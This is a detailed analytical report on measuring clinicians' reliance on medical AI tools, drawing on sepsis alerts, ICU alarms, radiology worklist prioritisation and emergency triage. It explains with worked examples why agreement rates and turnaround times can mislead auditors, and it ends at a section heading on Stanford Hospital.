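Clinicians who had recently used TREWS responded to alerts more often and dismissed fewer true cases. Practice may have taught them to trust the alerts. Alternatively, some clinicians may answer every alert while others avoid them. Habitual responders would then nearly always count as recent users, and training the rest might achieve little. Henry and colleagues point out that emergency staff spend more of their time in the EHR and see more of the alerts.

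Henry and colleagues suggest that evening and night staff dismissed more true cases because departments were fuller and dismissing seemed quicker than completing the sepsis page. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears in the table. The adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above 1, at 1.12, and since the three shifts cover the whole day, it is unclear what each shift was compared with. Before adjustment, the ratios were 0.87 for the day, 1.04 for the evening and 1.15 for the night.

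Some dismissals of true cases may not have been mistakes, because TREWS had clinicians judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it only later. The log does not record clinicians' reasons, which is partly why researchers also interviewed 20 TREWS users for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

### Faster antibiotics after confirmed alerts

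Among the 3,775 patients, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not respond within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00 hours). Evaluating the alert within three hours, whether the clinician confirmed or dismissed it, was associated with a smaller difference of 1.12 hours. Both figures are adjusted for the patient's condition, the time of day, how busy the unit was and the clinician's experience with TREWS.

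The 1.85 hours may reflect doctors' own belief that a patient had sepsis, rather than time that the alert saved. A doctor who believes this will tend both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics, and would often have ordered them without any alert. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have obvious sepsis and receive antibiotics after one hour, while the other 40 have puzzling symptoms and receive them after three. If doctors confirm the alerts for the obvious cases and dismiss the rest, confirmed patients get antibiotics two hours sooner than the others, even though the alerts changed nothing.

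Workload could have a similar effect, since a doctor too busy to open an alert for four hours is probably also slow to order antibiotics. The sequence of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured both the confirmation and the antibiotic order from the time of the alert. A doctor could have ordered the antibiotics first and confirmed the alert afterwards to complete the record.

The difference was 1.90 hours before adjustment and barely changed after it. The measured factors are therefore unlikely to explain it, but the EHR has no field for how ill a patient looked or how worried the doctor was. The study may have underestimated the difference because it included only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours. This excluded patients treated later, whose cases would include the worst results of wrongly dismissing an alert.

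In a companion study of deaths, researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* puts the reduction at about 18% and attributes it, along with the 1.85 hours, to the introduction of TREWS. But both studies compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they did not, all in hospitals using TREWS, so neither measured the effect of introducing it.

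One difference between the two groups may have been how sick the patients were. Clinicians were 46% more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient had severe acute illness, perhaps because a heart attack or stroke seemed to explain the symptoms. Such patients are more likely to die regardless of what clinicians enter on the TREWS page. The researchers adjusted for severity, but a severity score captures only part of the differences in how sick patients are. To find out how many lives the alerts saved, they would have needed to compare the patients in the study with similar patients whose clinicians received no alerts.

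### Alarms in a Bern intensive care unit

Noori and colleagues used the MedLog records from their Bern pilot to study BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory or respiratory failure. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The records covered 212 admissions and confirmed the complaint, with 16.5% of all alarms coming within the first hour. Patients who later developed organ failure had about the same rate of alarms in that hour as patients who remained stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. Doctors are usually at the bedside during that hour, and the team stopped sending them first-hour alarms.

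These early alarms would also distort an audit of responses. Staff carry out many tests and treatments in a patient's first hour, so an auditor who counted every action after an alarm would credit BEACON with care the patient would have received anyway.

To study responses to alarms, the team looked at tests of lactate, one of the measurements that define circulatory failure in the model. They used only alarms that followed at least eight hours without one, and compared them with randomly chosen times without an alarm in the same patients' stays. The probability of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm and 60% after a comparison time. The hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), so at any moment in the four hours, a patient not yet tested was 84% more likely to be tested after an alarm.

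An auditor who looked only at what followed alarms could have reported that staff responded to 74% of them with a lactate test. The probability of a test was 60% at other times, so at most about 14 tests per 100 alarms were additional. Even those may not be due to BEACON. Comparing each patient with herself removes differences between patients, but she was probably sicker when the alarm sounded than at a random time, and her decline could have prompted both the alarm and the test. All 212 admissions came from the part of a randomised trial in which staff received alerts, so the records contain no patients treated without them.

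Using the same records, Noori and colleagues found a fault in the model that nobody at the bedside had noticed. They selected predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the risk score should have been high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Staff test lactate often when they are worried, and the model appeared to have learned to treat a long gap since the last test as a sign that the patient was well.

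Earlier testing on stored data had found only a minor effect of this kind, but it excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the data go stale.

A falling score can reassure a doctor even when it has fallen only because the data are old. If she then decides that another lactate test is unnecessary, the data get older and the score falls further. Her decision would match the model's output, so an agreement statistic would count it in the model's favour. An auditor can find such cases only if the log records when staff took each measurement as well as its value.

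### "Handled" and "ignored" alerts in Ho Chi Minh City

In Noori and colleagues' Vietnamese pilot, a model used readings from a wearable pulse sensor to predict severe tetanus in 15 intensive care patients. The log recorded an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it on the screen and "ignored" if not. As the disease worsened, clinicians more often judged that the alerts reflected its true severity, yet they were more likely to ignore alerts about patients at the most severe grade. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were tired of alerts, were unsure how to interpret them, or already knew that these patients were very ill.

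The label "ignored" covers all of these. It may also cover clinicians who read the alert in email or Microsoft Teams instead of on the laptop, because the system sent alerts to all three.

These labels are weak evidence of how alerts affect care, because the alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, and the treating staff did not know about the alerts. The analysis of responses also covered only 06:00 to 16:00, when study clinicians were available. However, the model assigned a probability of at least 90% to 39.8% of alerts at night, compared with 14.6% during the day.

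For one patient, the researchers compared the clinician's responses to alerts with what happened next. The clinician confirmed eight alerts in the period leading up to the most severe grade. Another five alerts, which the clinician had dismissed or marked as uncertain, came within the six hours before staff recognised the change. The numbers are tiny, but the method is useful because an auditor can check whether patients deteriorated soon after a clinician rejected an alert.

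### Time stamps in a radiology queue

Radiologists have nothing to confirm or dismiss when AI reorders their worklist, so an auditor has to infer the effect from the order in which they read scans. The auditor needs four timestamps for each scan: when it reached the queue, when the AI result arrived, when a radiologist opened it and when the radiologist finished the report. In the following invented example, a radiologist starts work on a queue of head scans at 09:20.

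| Scan | Reached queue | AI result | Opened | Report finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00 | 09:04, no flag | 09:34 | 09:42 |
| B | 09:06 | 09:10, no flag | 09:43 | 09:50 |
| C | 09:15 | 09:19, suspected bleed | 09:21 | 09:33 |
| D | 09:48 | 09:55, suspected bleed | 09:51 | 10:02 |

Scan C was the last of the first three to arrive, but the radiologist opened it first, two minutes after the flag. A working triage tool should produce this order, although a call from the emergency department could have had the same effect. The AI cannot have changed when the radiologist opened scan D, because the flag arrived four minutes after the radiologist opened it. No other scan was waiting when the radiologist opened D, so there was also no order to change.

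Many studies report only turnaround time, from a scan's arrival to the finished report. By that measure, scan D was the tool's best result, at 14 minutes compared with 18 for scan C. Splitting turnaround into waiting time and reading time avoids crediting the tool for differences in reading time, since reordering a queue can shorten only the wait. Reordering also makes other patients wait longer, as when scan A stayed in the queue while the radiologist read C. An audit should therefore include unflagged scans, especially any with a bleed that the AI missed.

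Some published time savings do not measure changes in reading order. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a difference of about 59 minutes between the AI's interpretation time and the radiologists' for emergency brain scans. This does not show that any radiologist opened a scan sooner.

### Reading order in a Singapore hospital

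In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) measured waiting time separately from reading time at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again, using a list that AI had sorted into critical, urgent, nonurgent and normal, and a tool that drafted the reports.

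| Median time in minutes | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, all X-rays | 687.1 | 42.2 |
| Reading and reporting, all X-rays | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Turnaround, critical X-rays | 563.1 | 18.9 |
| Turnaround, normal X-rays | 671.9 | 64.3 |

The best evidence of reordering is the gap between critical and normal X-rays in the last column. With AI, turnaround was 45 minutes shorter for the typical critical X-ray than for the typical normal one, whereas turnaround without AI did not differ significantly by urgency. But only 28 X-rays were critical, and the team could not break down waiting time by urgency.

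The much larger fall in turnaround between the two sessions must have other causes, because moving some X-rays forward in a fixed queue moves others back, and here even the normal ones were about 90% faster. The drafting tool explains part of the fall, and the way the researchers measured time may explain more. They timed each X-ray from the start of a reporting session, not from when it arrived. If the eight radiologists shared the work equally, each had about 130 X-rays, which would take four to seven hours to read at two or three minutes each. The median wait in the first session was more than eleven hours, which suggests that the measured time also included breaks and other work. Sridharan and colleagues caution against treating turnaround in the study as a patient's waiting time.

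The drafting tool recorded radiologists' judgement more directly than the worklist did, because they had to accept or reject each finding the AI suggested. They removed at least one suggestion in 46.7% of cases and added a finding in 3.1%. A removal is good evidence that the radiologist considered the suggestion, but radiologists may have kept others without checking them.

### Brain haemorrhage, stroke and lung clots

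*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 imaging triage studies by Momin and colleagues, in which turnaround fell by an average of 12.3 minutes for clots in the lung, 20.5 for stroke, 4.3 for brain haemorrhage and 29.7 for chest diseases. Tools that reordered the worklist cut turnaround by 43.7%, while those that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%. A larger effect from reordering is plausible because it affects anyone who takes the top case, whereas a notification works only if the radiologist notices it and decides to act. But the comparison is between studies, and the departments may also have differed in queue length.

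Queue length probably explains some of the most striking results. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. A reduction that large is possible only where scans with bleeds used to wait more than eight hours. An emergency department whose radiologists already open head scans within 20 minutes would gain little from reordering them, even with a perfect model.

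The same review describes a stroke tool that detects blockages in large arteries of the brain. The time from scan to notifying the stroke team fell by 22 minutes, and the time from patient arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 23 minutes. The savings are almost equal, as one would expect if the team started earlier and worked at its usual pace. However, one cannot confirm from averages alone that the patients whose teams were notified sooner were the ones treated sooner.

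Other studies measure length of stay. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Petry and colleagues in which patients with brain haemorrhage averaged 10.92 days in hospital before a triage tool was introduced and 9.62 days afterwards. In another study, of 24,996 head scans, Davis and colleagues found that one group of patients spent 425 minutes in the emergency department, down from 471. Changes to staffing or discharge rules in the same period could produce similar falls. Without the times at which radiologists opened the scans, these figures don't show that the tool changed the reading order.

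### Faster reports with no faster diagnosis

A much larger study in England found that an AI worklist made reports faster but had no measurable benefit for patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that primary-care clinicians requested and the hospitals took and read. The AI analysed X-rays throughout the trial but moved abnormal ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, the trial assigned weekdays in blocks, five per fortnight.

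| Median time | Priority off | Priority on |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| X-ray to start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Among patients who had a CT scan within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups. English guidance recommends a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 88 patients had a same-day scan when priority was on, and 84 when it was off.

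Even the 13 hours saved on reports may overstate the benefit to the department. X-rays waited about two days for a report, so those from "on" and "off" days must often have been in the queue together. An X-ray flagged on a Tuesday with priority on could have overtaken Monday's X-rays, taken with priority off. That would have shortened the times for "on" days partly by lengthening those for "off" days.

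Woznitza and colleagues think that reporting did not speed up enough to affect the steps that followed, and that the hospitals lacked the capacity to read X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. Getting a report half a day sooner helps little if the patient then waits weeks for a CT scan. In an earlier study by members of the team, specially trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

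In the same trial, 53 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal and the radiologist reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some of these may be cases of underreliance, but the AI could mark an X-ray as abnormal for reasons unrelated to cancer, such as an enlarged heart. To identify the cases of underreliance, an auditor would have to look at each image and what the AI had marked on it.

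## What agreement between nurses and the AI shows

A triage nurse enters an urgency level for every patient, whereas a radiologist working through a reordered queue never records an opinion about its order. If the hospital stores the nurse's level next to the one the AI recommended, an auditor can calculate how often the two match without asking anyone to do extra work. This match rate covers every visit, but it is weak evidence of whether nurses relied on the AI.

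### Three emergency departments before and after

The largest study of this kind, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025), examined the tool that Levin and colleagues later used for their economic analysis. Taylor and colleagues compared 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and after each of three US emergency departments introduced the tool. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company in the Danaher group, funded the study.

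Before the tool arrived, nurses gave a high urgency level (1 or 2) to 78.8% of the patients who later went to intensive care or died in hospital. Afterwards, the share was 83.1%. There was no clear change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

Nurses did not achieve the first result by giving more patients a high level. The counts below come from Levin and colleagues, with the first row calculated by subtraction.

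| Urgency level | Visits before | Visits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 | 22,721 | −48 |
| 3 | 40,701 | 36,223 | −4,478 |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 | 32,300 | +12,366 |
| All | 83,404 | 91,244 | +7,840 |

Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to almost the same number of patients in both periods, but in the second period those patients included a larger share of the critically ill. This is what one would hope to see from a useful tool.

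The counts also give a rough minimum for how many levels changed. If all 7,840 additional visits were for minor problems and the other patients resembled those in the first period, about 4,500 visits, or 5% of the second period, must still have received a less urgent level than nurses would have given them before. The true number could be much higher, because a patient the tool moved from level 3 to 2 cancels out one it moved from 2 to 3.

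The assumption that the other patients were similar may be wrong. The departments introduced the tool between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. If those were the first and last launch dates, at least two of the three departments compared a mostly winter period with a mostly summer one, and the earliest comparison began just before the first full winter of the COVID-19 pandemic. Critically ill patients may have been easier to recognise in one period than the other.

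### Why better nurses may agree more often

Taylor and colleagues also divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study, nurses with high agreement generally outperformed the AI alone, while those with low agreement always did worse than it. A manager might conclude that the low-agreement nurses should agree with the tool more often.

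The results do not show that agreeing improved anyone's triage. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS", their abbreviation for the clinical decision support tool. A short calculation shows how skill alone could produce the pattern. Suppose the decision is simply whether a patient needs high urgency, and the AI is right for 80% of patients. Nurse Adams is right for 90% and Nurse Brook for 60%. Neither of them ever looks at the AI's output, and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, a nurse matches the AI when both are right or both are wrong:

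P(agreement) = P(nurse right) × P(AI right) + P(nurse wrong) × P(AI wrong)

This gives an agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, for Adams and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, for Brook. As in the study, the nurse who agrees with the AI more often outperforms it and the one who agrees less often does worse than it, even though neither relied on the tool. Following the AI every time would raise Brook's accuracy from 60% to 80% but lower Adams's from 90% to 80%.

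The high-agreement nurses did better than the AI, and their advantage must have come from patients on whom they disagreed with it, because a nurse who always agreed would perform exactly as well as the AI. These nurses apparently knew when to depart from the recommendation, or they were good at triage and would have assigned the same triage levels without the AI.

The groups could also have had different patients. A nurse who mostly works shifts with many sprained ankles will often agree with the tool and make few serious mistakes. An auditor who can identify the nurses in records from before and after the tool arrived could compare each nurse's accuracy in the two periods. If the high-agreement nurses were already more accurate without the tool, skill would be the more likely explanation. Randomly assigning the tool would be a stronger test.

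### A thousand patients

To see what agreement leaves out, suppose nurses decide whether each of 1,000 patients is high urgency. For each patient, a nurse makes a first judgement, sees the AI's answer and then enters a final decision. The first judgement matches the AI's answer for 700 patients, and the nurses keep all of these judgements. Of the other 300, the nurses switch to the AI's answer for 90 and keep their own for 210.

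Final agreement is 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. Nurses switched to the AI's answer in 90 of the 300 initial disagreements, a switch rate of 30%. Suppose an expert later establishes who was right in each disagreement.

| Initial disagreements | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse switched to the AI's answer | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Nurse kept the first judgement | 108 | 102 | 210 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |
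| Share switched | 40% | 15% | 30% |

The nurses followed 40% of the AI's correct advice. They also followed 15% of its wrong advice, which is overreliance. They switched to the right decision 72 times and to the wrong one 18 times, so they made 54 more correct decisions with the AI than they would have made alone.

Nurses with much worse judgement could have had the same switch rate. If they had switched in 30% of cases whether the AI was right or wrong, they would have made 54 good switches and 36 bad ones, for a net gain of only 18. If all 90 switches had been to wrong answers, the AI would have caused 90 mistakes and prevented none. Final agreement would be 79% in all three scenarios.

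If the hospital stores only the AI's answer and the nurse's final decision, as is usual, the auditor sees 790 matches and 210 mismatches. In each match, the nurse may have agreed with the AI from the start, or she may have first disagreed and then switched. No mismatch can be a switch to the AI's answer, so the number of such switches could be anywhere from 0 to 790. If no nurse who first agreed with the AI later changed her answer, the switch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 79%.

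A better statistical model cannot narrow this range using the two columns alone, because they don't include the nurses' first judgements. The auditor needs either those judgements or outside evidence of what they would have been.

In the three emergency departments, the software asked nurses for their own triage level and whether they agreed with the recommendation. An answer to the second question is better evidence that a nurse paid attention to the recommendation than a matching level is. But she gave it after seeing the recommendation, so "agree" could mean that she already held that view, that the tool had changed her mind, or that she had not yet formed a view.

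Nurses may also enter the AI's answer without believing it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union. Of those surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Within that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. A union survey may attract nurses with complaints, and the questions also covered staffing decisions, so these percentages do not describe triage. Nurses in the Taylor study were free to enter a different level, but an auditor should still check a hospital's rules on overriding the AI before treating agreement there as trust.

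### Measures of appropriate reliance

The two percentages in the table correspond to measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define for decisions with a first judgement, a piece of advice and a final judgement:

Relative AI reliance = (first judgement wrong, AI right, nurse switches) ÷ (first judgement wrong, AI right)

Relative self-reliance = (first judgement right, AI wrong, nurse does not switch) ÷ (first judgement right, AI wrong)

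In the example, relative AI reliance is 72/180, or 40%, so underreliance is 60%. Relative self-reliance is 102/120, or 85%, so overreliance is 15%. A nurse who always recognised which answer was right would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues keep the two measures separate because one can change without the other. They tested this outside hospitals by asking 200 online participants to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 72% without highlighting and 69% with it. A single agreement figure would have shown that people followed the AI more often, but not that the increase was mainly in following good advice.

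They also propose a strict test, under which reliance is appropriate overall only if the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. The nurses in the example fail it. In the 300 disagreements, their final answers are right 174 times, compared with 120 for their first judgements and 180 for the AI. The other 700 answers are the same for all three. The nurses did better with the AI than without it, but they would have made six more correct decisions if they had followed it every time.

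Both formulas leave out the 700 cases of initial agreement. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell objectively whether a person whose view the AI confirmed relied on the AI or on herself. This is reasonable for an experiment but leaves a gap in a safety audit. A nurse who skips a second blood pressure reading because the AI confirms her first impression has relied on it without changing her assessment, and neither formula counts her case.

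Other researchers do count these cases, which can change the results a lot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about half used what it calls the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, regardless of the person's initial answer. Suppose the nurses and the AI were both wrong for 50 of the 700 patients about whom they initially agreed. The same records then give the following results.

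| Measure | Initial disagreements only | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 18 of 120 (15%) | 68 of 170 (40%) |
| Underreliance | 108 of 180 (60%) | 108 of 830 (13%) |

An auditor using the first column would worry that nurses ignore good advice, while an auditor using the second would worry that they accept bad advice. Either percentage is therefore nearly useless in a report that omits its denominator. The first column is better for estimating how the AI changed decisions, because it leaves out the 50 patients the nurses would have been wrong about anyway. The second includes all the AI's mistakes that reached a patient.

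The name "switch fraction" has a similar problem. Raees and Papangelis define it as how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. Calculated over all patients in the example, it is 9%, not 30%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definitions lack a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to distinguish good advice from bad separately. In the example, the nurses were fairly good at telling which advice to follow, since they were more than twice as likely to switch when the AI was right. But they switched too seldom, given that the AI was right in 60% of disagreements. The distinction is useful because training the nurses to spot the AI's errors would not address how seldom they switched.

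Recent experiments also show that an overall score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people recognise wrong advice. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

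These measures have had little testing on clinicians at work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often paid online workers. The formulas also fit a yes-or-no decision better than a five-level scale. If the right level is 2, but the nurse first thinks 4 and the AI suggests 3, both formulas exclude the case because both answers are wrong. The nurse therefore gets no credit for moving to 3, even though it is closer to the right level.

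### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement arises simply because most patients fall into the same category. If a nurse and an AI each gave high urgency to a random 25% of patients, they would still agree about 62.5% of them: 6.25% whom both rated high and 56.25% whom neither did. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

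With 79% observed agreement and these proportions, kappa is (0.79 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a five-level scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which treats a difference of one level as less serious than a difference of three.

Kappa is useful for comparing hospitals with different patients, since a department where 90% of visits are minor will have high raw agreement whatever its nurses do. But it corrects only for the agreement expected from how often the nurses and the model use each category. It does not remove agreement that arises because a nurse and the model both responded to the same low blood pressure, so it cannot show whether the nurse relied on the model or reached the same correct rating independently.

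Two people can reach a high kappa without AI. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* found a weighted kappa of 0.701 between nurses' and physicians' triage levels, and cites an earlier Boston study in which nurses and a researcher chose the same level for 77% of patients. If a nurse and an AI reach similar values, the most likely reason is that both ratings reflect how ill the patient is.

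Neither raw agreement nor ordinary kappa shows the direction of a disagreement. An article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes a language model that gave the correct ESI level in 56% of cases, close to the 59% often quoted for people. It rated 2 patients in 100 as less urgent than they were, which leaves about 42 rated as more urgent than they were. A nurse who agreed with this model more often would miss fewer sick patients but would send more people with minor problems to the front of the queue. According to the article, rating urgency too low can be fatal, while rating it too high may lead only to additional tests. An auditor should therefore count the two errors separately, including among switches. If 12 of the 18 bad switches in the example were from a correct "high" to a wrong "low", the auditor should review those 12 cases before calculating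 any more percentages.

### Deciding which level was right

No available standard for the right triage level is neutral. Taylor and colleagues used later events such as intensive care, which hospitals record for every patient. But triage can affect whether these events happen. If a nurse gives a woman with a severe asthma attack level 2 and prompt treatment keeps her out of intensive care, she isn't counted as a critical-care patient the nurse correctly identified. If a nurse gives her level 4 and she gets worse in the waiting room, her intensive care stay will seem to show that she needed level 2 all along.

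The outcomes also favour the tool because a study that uses critical care as its standard measures nurses against what the tool's model was trained to predict. A suicidal patient may need level 2 without needing intensive care or surgery. A nurse who overrides the tool for that patient may be right, but the study's main result would not include her decision.

Another approach is to have an expert decide. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), emergency doctors in Riyadh and ChatGPT each assigned triage levels to 138 patients, and a senior emergency doctor settled the discrepancies. Reviewing only the discrepancies saves time and is enough for calculating relative AI reliance and self-reliance, but it misses patients for whom the doctor and the AI chose the same wrong level. An audit can check for these errors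 with little extra work by having the expert also review a random sample of agreements, without being told which cases are agreements.

Using two standards can show whether a conclusion depends on which standard is chosen. *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation* studied triage in 108 emergency departments and found that sicker patients very often waited longer than healthier ones. It defined "sicker" both by information available beforehand and by what happened later. If overreliance looks high by one standard and low by the other, the auditor should report both figures, because the difference may come mostly from patients whose illness nobody could have recognised at the triage desk.

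### Recording the nurse's first judgement

A hospital can collect nurses' first judgements by adding one question to the triage screen. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, did this at six emergency departments in the Mount Sinai Health System in New York in September and October 2024. At the end of triage, the software required the nurse to predict, "yes" or "no", whether the hospital would admit the patient. The team later compared these answers with a model's predictions for the same visits. The AI did not influence care, so its output cannot have affected the nurses' answers.

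The study covered 53,755 visits and 574 nurses, and 46,912 visits (87%) had a recorded answer.

| | Nurses | Model, threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients identified | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Discharged patients identified | 85.7% | 88.9% |

These figures concern admission, not urgency, and they don't measure reliance because the nurses received no advice. The study does record what nurses think before they see an AI's output, which the 1,000-patient example lacks. Before the tool goes live, an auditor with such data can count the disagreements and find out whether the nurses or the AI t⁠end to be right. If the hospital later shows nurses the model's prediction and asks for a second answer, it can calculate the switch rate and both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

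The first set of answers gives a baseline even without a second question. Suppose nurses agree with the model's urgency decision for 70% of patients when it is hidden and 79% when it is on the screen. If nothing else changed, the net shift towards the AI is about 9 patients in 100. With only the 79% figure, the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 79. The net shift doesn't identify which patients' decisions changed, and some decisions may have moved away from the AI while more moved towards it.

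The Mount Sinai model's inputs include the nurse's triage notes and the ESI level she has just chosen, which would complicate an audit. Nover and colleagues found that this level was among the model's strongest individual predictors, so part of any agreement would come from the model's use of the nurse's own judgement. If she underestimates how sick a patient is and enters level 4, the model's estimate is likely to fall, and she may take the low estimate as confirmation that she was right. Before interpreting agreement, an auditor should check which inputs came from the person whose judgement the model is supposed to support.

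### The cost of asking

The most obvious drawback is the time required. The six Mount Sinai departments receive about 500,000 visits a year. If the question takes ten seconds at each visit, nurses would spend nearly 1,400 hours a year answering it, mostly while other patients are waiting.

Nurses may also answer less often and less carefully once the novelty wears off. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) examined more than five years of records from an Ontario emergency department that had added a similar question in 2019 to speed up inpatient planning. No AI was involved. Nurses could not normally skip the question, yet only 83% of 162,392 visits had an answer, and the monthly share ranged from 63% to 94%. Among patients at the most urgent level, the share was 52%, probably because staff triaged some of them on paper.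 An audit that relied on this question would therefore have the biggest gaps in its data on the most urgent patients, for whom mistakes matter most.

Nurses in Ontario identified 36.6% of the patients who counted as admissions, well below the 64.8% at Mount Sinai. The two studies defined admission differently, but the Ontario figure was still only 38.9% when Armstrong and colleagues counted only admissions at the original visit. They found that sensitivity was relatively high in the first month and then fell, and they suggest nurses had made more effort while the system was new. The predictions had no immediate effect on emergency care, and nurses received no training or feedback.

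A careless first answer can make nurses appear to rely on the AI more than they do. A nurse in a hurry might intend to answer "urgent" but click "not urgent" to get to the next screen. If she then saw the AI's correct rating of "urgent" and entered the answer she had intended all along, the log would record a switch to correct advice.

Asking for a first judgement can also change the second one. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* notes that a nurse's initial impression of a patient as stable can anchor her judgement and bias her towards a less urgent level. Recording that impression might make her more reluctant to abandon it, which would lower the switch rate. It might also make her think harder before she sees the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis list methods that have improved appropriate reliance, including "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system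 so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Either way, the audit would measure a triage process that differs from the hospital's usual one.

A hospital can limit these drawbacks by asking the question in a random sample of visits and exempting patients who need immediate treatment. If nurses' final levels match the AI's about as often in sampled visits as in ordinary ones, the question probably hasn't changed their behaviour much. If they match clearly less often in sampled visits, where nurses have to answer first, nurses may be accepting the AI's level in ordinary visits before forming their own view.

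## Trials, threshold comparisons and simulations

Asking nurses for a first judgement takes time and may change their second one. An auditor can avoid both problems by comparing patients whose clinicians received the AI's output with similar patients whose clinicians did not. This separates the AI's influence from the influence of information available to both the clinician and the AI, such as a low blood pressure.

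Suppose a sepsis model flags 200 patients in a month, and the software sends alerts for a random 100 of them. Doctors order antibiotics within an hour for 70 of the 100 patients with an alert and 55 of the 100 without one. Apart from chance, the alerts led to a net increase of 15 prompt orders. They might have sped up treatment for 20 patients and delayed it for five.

### Silent periods

During a silent period, the model runs on real patients and the hospital stores its outputs, but clinicians cannot see them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that researchers can then know what the tool would have recommended for an unassisted decision. An auditor can use these records to measure how often nurses reach the model's answer on their own.

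If a hospital hides the output from everyone until a launch date, the patients or the staffing may change at the same time, which is also a weakness of the before-and-after study of three emergency departments. Hiding the output from some clinicians while others see it avoids this problem.

The model's outputs may also change after launch. An alert can prompt a blood test, and the result changes the patient's next score. Later alerts in the visible period may therefore have no equivalent in the silent one. Comparing only each patient's first alert is safer, because no earlier alert can have affected that patient's data.

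### The alert threshold at Stanford Hospital

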